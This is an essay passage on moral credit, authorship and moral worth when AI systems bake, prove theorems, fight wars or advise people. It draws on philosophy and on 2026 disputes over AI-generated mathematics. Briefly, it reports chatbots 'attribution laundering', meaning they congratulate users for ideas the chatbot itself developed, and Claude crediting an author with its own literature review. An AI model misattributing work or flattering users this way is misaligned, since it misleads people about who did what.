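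The achievement may only have moved to the people who built the program, but a few dozen engineers could then have what thousands of doctors used to share. Whether this is a loss depends partly on whether those doctors find other difficult things to do.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that people who use AI to produce text or images may deserve little credit for good results and still deserve full blame for bad ones. Credit usually requires effort or skill, and AI reduces the need for both. Blame often requires only a failure to take reasonable care, which AI does not make more excusable. Suppose Rosa knows that her neighbour is allergic to nuts and doesn't tell the robot. She deserves no praise for the baking if the cookies are delicious, but she deserves much of the blame if they make him ill.

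The same asymmetry would arise without a machine, for example if Rosa had ordered the cookies from a bakery. It shrinks as the user contributes more. If Rosa had worked out a recipe that was safe for him and tasted like his wife's, she would have earned some of the praise for how the cookies turned out.

A later experiment suggests that the public sees credit similarly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about people who produced something beneficial or harmful using a standard language model, a model trained further on their own earlier writing, or no AI. They generally gave more credit for good results to people who used the personalised model than to those who used the standard one. For harmful results, the type of model mostly made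 no significant difference to the blame. People seem to see work as more a person's own when it draws on what that person did before, and they might see Rosa's cookies that way if her robot had learned to bake by watching her.

### Feeling like the author

How much credit someone deserves for an act is a separate question from whether they feel that they did it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) report two online experiments on people who give a computer an instruction. When people cause something on purpose, the time between their action and its effect usually seems shorter to them than it was. The experiments relied on this shortening, which psychologists use as a measure of the feeling of having done something.

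In the first experiment, 36 people pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then spoke a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants underestimated the time between pressing the key and hearing the beep, but overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. By this measure, they felt they had produced the beep but not the movement. This did not depend on whether they had chosen the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and let the computer choose.

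In the second experiment, 50 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points, which gave them a reason to care about the result. The voice now responded directly to the key press. Participants again seemed to feel that they had produced the computer's announcement, but not the ghost's movement. Didion and colleagues also asked them outright how much they had caused the movement, on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants mostly said that they had caused it when they had picked the direction, and that they had not when the computer had picked at random.

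If this applies to the cookies, Rosa would not feel that she had made the robot's batch, but on reflection she might say that she had brought it about. She would be more likely to say so if she had asked for ginger cookies than if she had told the robot to do something nice. But the tasks in the experiments were very simple, and the timing measure covered only the gap between the voice and the movement, not the whole time from the key press onwards. We also can't tell from the game whether people accept blame as readily as credit, because players who could choose picked the winning direction 99% of the time.

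People can also be wrong about how much they contributed. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, worries that chatbots encourage a similar mistake. In what Tuor calls attribution laundering, a user types a half-formed thought, and the chatbot develops it into an idea and then congratulates the user on the insight.

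The essay documents one example from its own writing, though it reports no measurements. Tuor wrote it with Anthropic's model Claude, and colours in the text show whose ideas were whose. In one draft, Claude credited Tuor with finding a gap in earlier research, and Tuor had to point out that Claude had done the literature review. Even with the colours, Tuor remains unsure how to divide credit for the ideas.

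### Whether credit is a reason to act

Even if Rosa would earn more credit by baking, it doesn't follow that she should bake. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976), Bernard Williams discussed the complaint that people who refuse to do something terrible for the sake of a better outcome are thinking too much about themselves. He thought the complaint was fair when someone cares more about being a caring person than about other people. If Rosa bakes to be the sort of neighbour who bakes, she is thinking about herself when she should be thinking about a man who has lost his wife.

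But Williams did not think that everyone who acts on a deep commitment has this fault. A person can act out of pity without thinking about their own pity. For Williams, people with integrity act on motives that are deeply their own, and integrity is not itself a motive. A defender of credit can similarly argue that credit may be good to have without being a good thing to aim at, much as people enjoy a party more when they aren't checking whether they are enjoying it. Rosa baked the cookies for her neighbour's sake, and it is also good for Rosa that she baked them.

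This reply leaves a difficulty. Her neighbour's comfort gives Rosa no reason to prefer baking to asking the robot, and if she may not think about credit, it is hard to see what else could decide it. She might say that she wants to do something for him herself. That is a thought about her own part, but it need not be about praise or standing, since she could want it even if nobody else would ever know and she would forget it herself by the following week.

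Her wish to bake the cookies herself would become self-indulgent if insisting on it left her neighbour worse off. If letting the robot bake would free her to spend the afternoon with him, and he would much prefer that, she should let it. A wish to do something oneself can reasonably decide the choice when the outcomes are equal, and perhaps when they are nearly equal, but it seems harder to justify as the other person's loss grows.

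The complaint also fails when the credit would go to somebody else. An old man is working on the last clue of the last crossword he will ever do. His daughter sees the answer but keeps quiet. Her silence won't make him better at crosswords he will never do, and she gains nothing from it. She could even hint at the answer so subtly that he would believe he had found it himself and enjoy it just as much. If that would still be a little worse than letting him find it, then solving the clue himself matters apart from how it makes him feel. People who don't think it would be worse will probably also see no loss in the robot's cookies.

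### Credit for mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians faced these questions in 2026, when AI systems began to solve famous problems. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how a paper on a Paul Erdős problem about distances between points named only "OpenAI" as its author. After the blog mentioned the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Other mathematicians have divided the credit differently. Scientific American reported that a graduate student and a pair of professors submitted, on the same day, separate papers that proved the same result in quantum cryptography. They signed the papers with their own names and credited an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, with the core ideas.

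Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, hold that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration. Publishers who bar AI tools as authors usually say that a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, takes a similar view of books. Denmark's culture minister had told an entrepreneur who used AI on his autobiography that he had not written it himself. Bjerre replied that a text's author is the person who can answer for it, whoever or whatever did the work.

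However, a person can be responsible for something without deserving credit for it. A politician has to answer for every sentence of a ghostwritten memoir but deserves no praise for the prose. Likewise, a mathematician who signs a machine's proof takes the blame if it is wrong but has not discovered it. Some papers are signed by people but credit a model with the ideas, which keeps responsibility separate from credit.

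In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, even a supporter of the declaration calls its stance on human authorship political and says it does not follow from the concept of an author. Some mathematicians had refused to sign because they would credit an AI system that produced a valid proof. Large physics collaborations already decide authorship by policy. According to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, one such group in 1988 listed all its physicists as authors on its physics papers and included its engineers on the first paper.

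The best-known protest of the year was mainly about harm to mathematical understanding rather than credit. On 8 September OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations that describe how fluids flow. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies' race to solve such problems harms the field. They wrote that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that machines that produce answers faster and faster could leave people understanding less.

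People's understanding of mathematics is part of the outcome, so someone who thinks only outcomes matter could sign most of this statement. An announcement in November illustrates the concern. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, while working with Claude. The proof is roughly 250,000 pages long, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, so mathematicians will need a while to check whether it is correct, and probably longer to explain in a few sentences why the hypothesis is true.

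Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen notes that some human proofs are already too long for any one mathematician to absorb, and that what counts as understanding has changed before. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson would change what earns credit, so that a compelling new explanation of a result would count for a career much as a new proof has. Sanderson uses credit as an incentive, which gives it instrumental value but leaves open whether it has any other kind.

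The medallists' one complaint about credit is that hurried announcements fail to cite earlier work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent months developing for the fluid equations. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied it had any access to their work. In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers at once. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, found tremendous ideas in some of them but thought they broke the profession's rules on attribution. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, explains that anyone who proves a theorem must at least say which steps are new and which are well known.

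This complaint doesn't depend on whether credit gives anyone a reason to act. The uncredited mathematician is like a baker whose cookies Rosa bought and let her neighbour praise as her own, except that the mathematician is likely to find out and may need the credit to get a job. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, suggests that individuals may have to lose credit for progress to be faster, since proven truths are a product of humanity as a whole. That might be a reason for mathematicians to accept making fewer discoveries themselves. It is a weaker reason to leave their names out of other people's discoveries, because adding a citation takes very little time compared with finding a proof. Where nobody can trace an idea to its source, the Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to say so in the paper.

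Some mathematicians have lost something that better citations and explanations would not restore. Mint's *Zero-sum game* describes a doctoral student who wrote of a "spiritual crisis" and feared that mathematicians were becoming spectators. According to Revue21's *Maths et IA*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, told French radio that he had wept after the October release, and said that OpenAI had annihilated his field of research. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, had a more mixed reaction when Claude took 30 minutes to solve a problem that had stumped him. He told Coda Story that he was disconcerted but also relieved to be spared a dead end.

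If a machine cited every source and explained each proof so well that mathematicians understood it as fully as if a colleague had found it, the medallists' complaints about understanding and attribution would largely disappear. The student's complaint would remain, because the student wanted to be one of the people who find things out. The student could still prove theorems for pleasure, but nobody would know a theorem because of the student's work. Bradford's account fits this loss much better than it fitted the cookies, since finding a proof is difficult and takes a great deal of understanding.

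Other people also have an interest in the theorem. Nautilus recounts that in the mid-2000s, researchers developed the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Until then, a patient might have had to lie still in the scanner for half an hour, which was almost impossible for children without sedation. If a machine could have found the same mathematics ten years earlier, those children's parents could fairly have asked why they should wait for a person to do it.

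## Acting for the right reasons

A person can do the right thing and still deserve no moral credit for it, because of why they did it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him, but who does this only because a good reputation brings in customers. Kant thought that the shopkeeper does the right thing but that his act has no moral worth.

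An honest shopkeeper across the street gives another child the same amount because the money belongs to her. The two shopkeepers differ only in their reasons. If a machine could make correct decisions but could not act for reasons, its decisions might lack the moral worth that human decisions can have.

### What the shopkeeper lacks

One explanation is that the first shopkeeper does right by luck, because honesty happens to be profitable on his street. The same motive would lead him to shortchange a tourist who couldn't count the local coins and was about to fly home. Cunningham, in *Moral Worth & Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, describes people who avoid sweatshop goods merely to fit in with their ethically conscious friends. With different friends, they would presumably buy the goods. *From duty for the right reasons* turns this idea into a definition, on which a right act has moral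 worth if its motive makes it no accident that the act is right.

Acting for the right reasons can't require that the person would have acted rightly whatever happened. Suppose a woman dives into a river to save a stranger, but would have left him to drown if her dog had been in the water too. Her devotion to the dog is a fault, but she still deserves credit for the rescue. Whether someone acts for the right reasons depends on how their actual motive is connected to the rightness of what they did, and philosophers disagree about what that connection has to be.

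Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), hold that an act has moral worth when the person's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. Suppose it is right for a shopkeeper to give a child correct change because the money belongs to her. On their view, if he gives it to her for that reason, his act has moral worth even if he doesn't think about morality at all.

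Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), holds that an act has moral worth only if the person knows it is right and does it out of concern for doing what is right. Zoë Johnson King, in *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020), similarly holds that morally worthy acts are those in which someone deliberately does the right thing. On her view, someone who doesn't know that an act is right can't deliberately do the right thing by doing it, just as a man who hums a tune without knowing that it is Peru's national anthem hasn't deliberately hummed the anthem.

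The two views differ on Huckleberry Finn. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he has grown up believing that this is stealing. When he has a chance to turn Jim in, he can't do it, and decides that he must be wicked. Arpaly thinks that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself and is responding to Jim's humanity. Since that humanity is what makes it right to help Jim, she thinks Huck's act has moral worth even though he believes it is wrong. Sliwa and Johnson King think it doesn't, because Huck doesn't know that he is doing the right thing.

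They need not think badly of Huck. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), Johnson King says that people deserve praise both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. They can earn "extra credit" by putting good concerns into practice and deliberately doing good, and moral worth is a special case of this. So Huck could deserve praise for caring about Jim without earning the extra credit.

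Each view faces a difficult case. Barbara Herman imagined someone who, out of sympathy, helps a person struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. The person with the load is a thief. If he had been an honest removal man, the same sympathy would have led to a right act, apparently by luck. Arpaly and Markovits can reply that a person's need for help is a real reason to help in both cases, and that the person who helped the thief missed a stronger reason not to.

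Michael Stocker's example raises a problem for acting out of concern for what is right. A hospital patient is delighted when a friend visits, until the friend explains that he came because it was his duty. The patient wanted him to come for the patient's own sake. *From duty for the right reasons* describes a person, Michonne, who has both motives. She wants to save some villagers and also wants to do the right thing. Her concern for the villagers keeps her from being cold, and her concern for what is right would stop her from helping them rob the next village.

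### Whether motives affect what people should do

W. D. Ross argued that we can't have a duty to act from a particular motive, because we can't choose our motives at will. A person can decide to repay a debt this afternoon but can't decide to do it out of gratitude. If Kant's shopkeeper realised that he cared only about profit, he should still hand over the change. On this view, moral worth affects how we judge people but not what they should do.

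But a motive can change what kind of thing a person is doing. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) discusses an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum in which someone gives Mary flowers. The gift is generous if the aim is to cheer her up, but spiteful if the aim is only to make her boyfriend jealous. Even so, if the flowers would delight Mary and harm nobody, it is hard to say that a spiteful giver must not give them. The example supports the claim that a generous gift has a value that a spiteful one lacks, but lacking that value may not make the spiteful gift wrong.

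Motives could also matter to whoever chooses the decision-maker. Suppose the benefit office has two equally accurate officials. One reads the rules honestly, and the other dislikes claimants but has so far refused only claims that should be refused. The manager has a reason to prefer the honest one, since dislike is likely to cause mistakes eventually. That reason disappears if both will retire tonight and only one claim remains, which either would correctly refuse. A manager who still wants the honest official to handle it seems to value moral worth for its own sake. The preference may be weak, but an objection to a perfectly accurate machine on grounds of moral worth depends on a preference of this kind.

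### Machines with perfect verdicts

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed such an objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They wanted an argument against autonomous weapons that would hold however much the technology improved. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that they thought existing objections relied too much on faults engineers might fix, such as poor targeting, and applied equally to driverless cars.

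They began with an argument that machines cannot exercise moral judgment at all. A machine follows instructions, so people would first have to write moral judgment down as a set of rules. Philosophers such as John McDowell think this is impossible, because however subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically will sometimes give the wrong answer. Philosophical Disquisitions replied that a machine might learn from large numbers of examples instead of a written code. Language models now answer moral questions after learning mostly from examples, so the impossibility of writing a complete set of rules no longer looks like much of an obstacle.

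Purves and his colleagues' other argument would apply even to a machine that always made correct moral judgments. They hold that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. In their view, a machine can't act for reasons, because it has no beliefs and desires and can't take a fact to count in favour of doing something. They therefore see a moral objection to letting it decide whom to kill, even if it kills only legitimate targets. Just war theory has traditionally required those who take a country to war to have right intentions, and Purves and his colleagues extend the requirement to everyone who fights in the war.

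To support this, they describe a sociopath who joins the army of a country that is defending itself. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see harm to others as a reason to avoid an act. He likes following orders, obeys the rules of war and kills scores of enemy soldiers. Many people would be troubled by a policy of recruiting such men. Purves and his colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath in the relevant way, so the same people should be troubled by a policy of building such weapons.

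Purves and his colleagues don't claim that a machine's inability to act for reasons always rules out using it. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks a wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine that picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the machine would make 150 fewer mistakes. Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough improvement could justify using the machine, but they would still count its inability to act for reasons against it.

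Real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that, so far as reasons are concerned, a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Whether this is correct depends on how bad the wrong reasons are. Suppose that 80 of every 100 soldiers fire for the right reasons and 20 fire out of hatred, and that all of them hit only legitimate targets. If a right reason adds g to the value of an act, hatred subtracts b, and a machine's lack of reasons counts as zero, then

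value of the soldiers' reasons = 80g − 20b

The machines do better if b is more than four times g. Someone who thinks that killing from hatred is horrifying, and that killing for the right reasons is only what we should expect of a soldier, may well prefer the machines.

Dombrovszki also objects that commanders carry much of the responsibility for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough if they give their orders with the right intentions. Nobody expects a bullet to have reasons of its own. Purves and his colleagues can reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, selects its victims. They accept what this implies about landmines. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, but one improved to spare civilians would select its victims, and so would face an objection that the ordinary mine does not. This is an odd result, even though they add that sparing civilians would make the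 mine better in another respect.

They also have to explain why the objection doesn't rule out driverless cars, which may sometimes have to choose whom to hit. They answer that a car's purpose is peaceful and that it will rarely make such choices. Dombrovszki replies that they don't say how many lethal decisions would be too many.

### Good acts from bad motives

People often accept good acts from bad motives. A patient who needs a difficult operation will choose a surgeon who cares only about money and has 1% of patients die over a devoted one who has 3% die. A hospital will take money from a donor who wants only to see his name on the building. So we don't usually require the right motive before we let someone act. Motives may still matter in these cases, because each act also brings a large benefit that could outweigh a bad motive.

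A case with equal results is more informative. An old dog is in pain, and its owner has decided to have a vet put it down. One vet would do it because the dog is suffering. Another would be just as gentle but enjoys killing animals. Most owners would want the first vet, even if the dog would notice no difference and the second vet would never harm a healthy animal. If the choice were between the second vet and a machine that gave the injection when the owner pressed a button, many would choose the machine. They seem to object to the second vet's bad motive, which a machine doesn't have.

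It is harder to say what they would think of a machine that decided for itself when the dog should die. Some would object, but perhaps because they think the decision belongs to the owner, which is a different complaint. Purves and Jenkins later wrote about autonomous weapons with Michael Skerker. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why being killed by a machine should be significantly worse than being killed by a person. (Some critics appeal to the victim's dignity, which doesn't depend on moral worth.)

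The argument from moral worth is even weaker for a refused benefit claim. Purves and his colleagues apply their requirement only to serious moral decisions, especially those about life and death. The woman whose claim the office refuses may be glad to think that an official acted conscientiously, but an official who cared only about finishing quickly could have sent her the same correct letter. If she has no complaint about that official's motives, it is hard to see why she should complain that a machine has no motives.

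### Whether a moral agent must have feelings

Purves and his colleagues assume that machines cannot act for reasons. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues more fully for a similar conclusion. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. It gives to charity and moves its foot when someone complains that it is standing on theirs, but it has never felt pain, sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that neither such a creature nor an algorithm could be a moral agent, meaning a being that can be morally responsible for what it does.

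The argument starts from the idea that a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons. To treat someone's pain as a reason to stop, a creature has to understand what pain is and care about it. Véliz thinks that understanding pain requires having felt some, though not every kind, and that a being that feels nothing can't value anything. A robot might offer to carry a person's heavy shopping, but the strain on the person's arms would only trigger an instruction, because the robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them.

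A functionalist about morality thinks it is enough for a system to work in the right way, whatever it feels. Suppose the robot offers to help because the bags are heavy, withdraws the offer when the person says they want the exercise, and offers again when they start to stumble. A functionalist would say the person's difficulty is the robot's reason for helping. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody could persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but people now routinely change what a chatbot does by arguing with it in ordinary language. Véliz could answer that these arguments are just more input to a system that doesn't care about anything, but the case against machines would then depend on their lack of feeling instead of what they fail to do.

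Véliz makes two replies to functionalists. The first is that machines will only ever follow rough substitutes for moral reasons. A program that avoids making people cry, as a substitute for avoiding suffering, would refuse to vaccinate children, and even if programmers added an exception for vaccines, there would always be cases they hadn't foreseen. This reply questions whether a machine's verdicts would be correct, so it doesn't apply to a machine with perfect verdicts. The second is that if people treat machines as moral agents, those who design and use them will escape blame. That is a good reason to keep blaming designers, but a machine could be a moral agent without excusing them, just as an officer who gives a criminal order is still to blame when a soldier carries it out.

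Véliz also thinks that punishing a robot would be an empty show, since it values nothing that anyone could take away. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to interpret human blame and respond to it properly, because it will certainly make some mistakes. This gives people a practical reason to build robots that respond to blame, but a robot might improve in response to blame without deserving it.

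Véliz points out that some psychopaths are highly intelligent and can talk about morality, yet feel no remorse or sympathy, so intelligence alone doesn't make someone a moral agent. But psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain. They lack concern for other people, and the example leaves open whether a being could have that concern without feeling anything.

*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) objects that people are good at recognising moral agents even though they can't tell whether anyone else is conscious, so consciousness can't be part of what they are looking for. A critic might reply that people recognised gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about its atomic structure, though that structure was what made it gold. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much more uncertain. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) describes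 an alien called TJ who arrives on Earth, speaks English and gets along with people. If scientists discovered that TJ's brain was made of gummy worms, would we have to change our minds about whether TJ could do wrong?

Gudmunsen and Semler both conclude that a moral agent need not be conscious, but they argue that existing machines aren't moral agents. Semler thinks these machines lack mental states and have very little moral understanding. Gudmunsen thinks a moral agent must respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that no machine yet meets both conditions. *Are current AIs moral agents* also rejects Véliz's argument from feeling, but argues that current systems aren't moral agents because they can't bear responsibility.

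In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) stress that AI systems get their values from training and can't critically revise them. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed its values. But we usually regard such people as moral agents, even if we blame them less, so the comparison doesn't rule out moral agency in machines. Formosa and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a future system could have a limited kind of moral agency without being conscious.

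If acting for the right reasons does not require feeling, then a machine that understood why a claimant's circumstances mattered, and decided accordingly, would be acting for the right reasons, perhaps more consistently than a tired official. The objection from moral worth would then apply only to machines that lacked this understanding, and would not be a general reason to prefer human decision-makers.

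Semler argues that handing moral decisions to machines that are not moral agents is wrong even if the results are reliable and accurate, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. But a sprinkler that puts out a fire also replaces a brave rescue with a mere event, and no one thinks the residents have lost anything. The owner may also have installed it out of concern for them, in which case somebody did act for the right reasons, only earlier. Likewise, a minister could introduce a machine to decide benefit claims because it wrongly refuses fewer people. But nobody would have considered the particular claimant's circumstances and acted on them. Semler needs a reason to think that someone should have, and it can't just be that an action is better than an event, because that would count against the sprinkler too.

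### Following a machine that is always right

A person could also keep making the decisions but rely on a machine to tell them what is right. Robert Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), imagined an app that answers any moral question a user types. Suppose everyone knows that such a machine's verdicts are correct, but it gives no reasons for them. Maya's father has dementia. Every evening he asks when his wife will be home, although she died two years ago. Maya doesn't know whether to tell him the truth, so she asks the machine. It answers that she should not tell him tonight, and she talks to him about the garden instead.

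This is moral deference, which means accepting someone else's moral judgment because they made it, without understanding the reasons for it. Deferring to a machine about morality seems stranger than relying on one for a weather forecast or a drug dose. Part of the strangeness may come from doubting that a machine could know what is right, but we have supposed that this one does.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that people like Maya lack moral understanding. Maya knows that she shouldn't tell her father, but she doesn't understand why. Hills treats this kind of understanding as a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow an explanation of why something is right or wrong, give one in their own words, and work out the verdict from the reasons, and can do the same in a similar case where the facts are a little different. If Maya's father asks tomorrow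 whether his brother is still alive, she will have to consult the machine again.

Hills thinks that understanding matters partly because people should be able to justify what they do to others. If Maya's brother asks why she is deceiving their father, she can only tell him what the machine answered. Understanding also matters for moral worth. Talking about the garden is presumably right because the truth would make her father grieve all over again, and he would soon forget it. Maya isn't acting on that reason, because she hasn't seen it. Hills concludes that we have strong reasons to form our own moral views and not simply defer, though we can still treat other people's opinions as advice to think about.

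The two sides in the disagreement over Huck can reverse their verdicts on Maya. Arpaly and Markovits can praise Huck because he responds to the right reasons, even though he doesn't know that his act is right. They can deny that Maya's act has moral worth because she doesn't respond to the reasons that make it right. Sliwa can say that it does have moral worth, since Maya wants to do the right thing and knows what that is. Whether deference takes away moral worth therefore depends on which account is correct, and few people have firm enough opinions about both cases to settle that.

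*In Defense of Moral Testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that moral deference can be a sign of good character. People often ask friends for moral advice when they are too upset or too involved to trust their own judgment. Deference looks bad mainly when any decent person could answer the question. If Maya had to ask whether she may hit her father when he annoys her, the problem would be her ignorance, and taking the machine's advice would be the best part of her conduct.

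David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) adds an argument from risk. If a mistake would wrong someone, we should try to make it less likely, even if that means relying on a better judge. Suppose Maya would handle 80 of every 100 such evenings correctly by herself, and all 100 with the machine. If she insists on deciding by herself, she treats her father wrongly on 20 evenings for the sake of her own understanding. That seems self-indulgent, like insisting on baking for a neighbour who would rather have company.

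Enoch's argument is convincing about what Maya should do tonight, but it does not refute Hills's main point. Someone can accept that Maya should follow the machine and still think it would be better if she understood why. She could also follow its verdict tonight and think about the reasons tomorrow. Hills's concern applies most strongly to a person who has followed correct verdicts for so long that they no longer wonder about the reasons. We might hesitate to call such a person good, even if they never did anything wrong.

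Gudmunsen applies the same worry to the machine. He describes a "moral decision machine" that can respond to moral reasons, but argues that it isn't responsible for its decisions because it too relies on moral deference. If he is right, Maya is deferring to something that is also deferring, and at least in that respect the machine is no better placed than she is.

### An adviser that explains its reasons

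Suppose the machine does give reasons. It explains to Maya that her father forgets the answer every night, so each time he hears it as new, and that he mostly seems to want reassurance. Maya recognises this at once, because she remembers his face the last time she told him. She can now act on the reason that makes her choice right, explain it to her brother, and work out what to do when her father asks about his own brother. By Hills's standard she understands, and it makes no difference that the explanation came from a machine rather than a nurse.

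But she could also accept an explanation the same way she accepted the verdict, repeating that her father's distress outweighs his right to the truth without understanding why. One way to test her understanding is to change the facts. If he asks about his wife because he is about to sign a new will, he may need to know that she is dead. Someone who understood the explanation should notice the difference without asking the machine.

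A correct verdict might also come with a false explanation. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Dina Babushkina describes a program that is good at telling dogs from wolves, but does it by looking for snow, because every picture of a wolf in its training data had snow in the background. If the program explained its answers by pointing to the shape of the ears, people would probably believe it and think they had learned something about wolves. Similarly, a moral adviser whose verdicts were always correct could give Maya a plausible but mistaken reason. She would then do the right thing for the wrong reason, and might do the wrong thing the next time she decided without help. Babushkina argues that people who use AI to make decisions are obliged to evaluate the reasons for acting, and this seems to apply to the machine's explanations as much as to its verdicts.

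Even a true explanation may not show Maya why one consideration outweighs the others. Her father might have made her promise years ago never to lie to him. The machine could list this promise, his distress and his poor memory, and then tell her that tonight the distress matters most. If McDowell is right that no set of rules captures moral judgment, there may be no further principle that shows why. Maya would have to see this for herself, as people do when they have cared for someone for a long time. If she can't, she understands which considerations matter but still defers to the machine about how much each one matters.

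## The value of choosing for oneself

Maya was deciding how to treat her father, so she could hardly defend a worse answer by saying it was her own. Many other decisions mostly affect the person who makes them, such as what to study, where to live or whom to marry. People often want to make these choices themselves even when they admit that someone else would choose better. This wish is easier to defend, because a mistake would mostly harm them. It still needs a reason, since choosing a dull job doesn't make it less dull.

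### Scanlon's three values of choice

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), Scanlon describes three kinds of reason for wanting what happens to depend on one's own choice, without claiming the list is complete. One is instrumental value, which a choice has when it makes a person more likely to get what they want. Scanlon usually has this reason to order his own food in a restaurant. But he may order badly if he is drunk or showing off his French, and at an exotic restaurant he would probably eat better if a friend who knew the cuisine ordered for him.

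Representative value, which Scanlon first called "demonstrative" value, comes from what a choice expresses. On his wedding anniversary, Scanlon wants to choose his wife's present himself, even though he knows she would pick a better one, because he wants the gift to reflect his feelings about her, the time he was willing to spend and his memory of what she likes. He also wants to choose the pictures on his walls, though an art expert might choose better ones. Valuing a choice in this way is different from wanting credit for it. Someone with bad taste deserves no praise for their living room, but they may still be glad that it looks the way it does because of them.

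A choice has symbolic value when people normally make it for themselves, so that someone who doesn't get to make it seems less than competent. Scanlon's example in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) is a teenager whose mother insists on choosing the teenager's clothes. Even if the clothes are perfect, the teenager could reasonably feel humiliated.

To see which of these values remain when the result is the same, suppose Amit marries Sara in two different cases. In the first, he meets her at a party and proposes two years later. In the second, he promises to marry whomever a matching program picks, and it picks Sara. The marriages go equally well, and the program was exactly as likely as Amit to find someone who suited him. Instrumental value then gives him no reason to prefer the first case.

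Representative value does give him one. In the first case he is married to Sara because of what he noticed and liked about her. A suit made to a man's measurements fits him without expressing anything he thinks, and the same could be said of the second marriage, even though the program picked Sara because of his tastes. If representative value requires a result to come from a person's own judgment, and not just to match it, the program can't supply it, however accurately it predicts his tastes.

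Symbolic value is harder to classify. If everyone else chooses their own partner, Amit's neighbours may think less of him for letting a program do it. He might never find out, so he could be just as happy as if he had chosen for himself. But the neighbours' opinion is an effect of how he chose, so someone who thinks only outcomes matter can count it. Symbolic value also depends on custom. Scanlon thinks a law restricting a choice for people's own good is easier to justify when nearly everyone tends to choose badly, partly because the law then treats no group as inferior. Likewise, if everyone used the program, Amit would lose no standing by using it, though he still wouldn't have chosen his wife.

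Scanlon also distinguishes having a choice from making one. Suppose his gym is closing and warns him to empty his locker by 1 April. He means to go but forgets, and the gym gives his shoes to charity. He never decided to give them up, but he has little reason to complain, because he had a fair chance to keep them. If an assistant booked Amit's holidays and gave him a week to object, he would have a choice in this sense. That might be enough to protect his standing as a competent adult, but if he never looked at the bookings, the holidays would express nothing about him.

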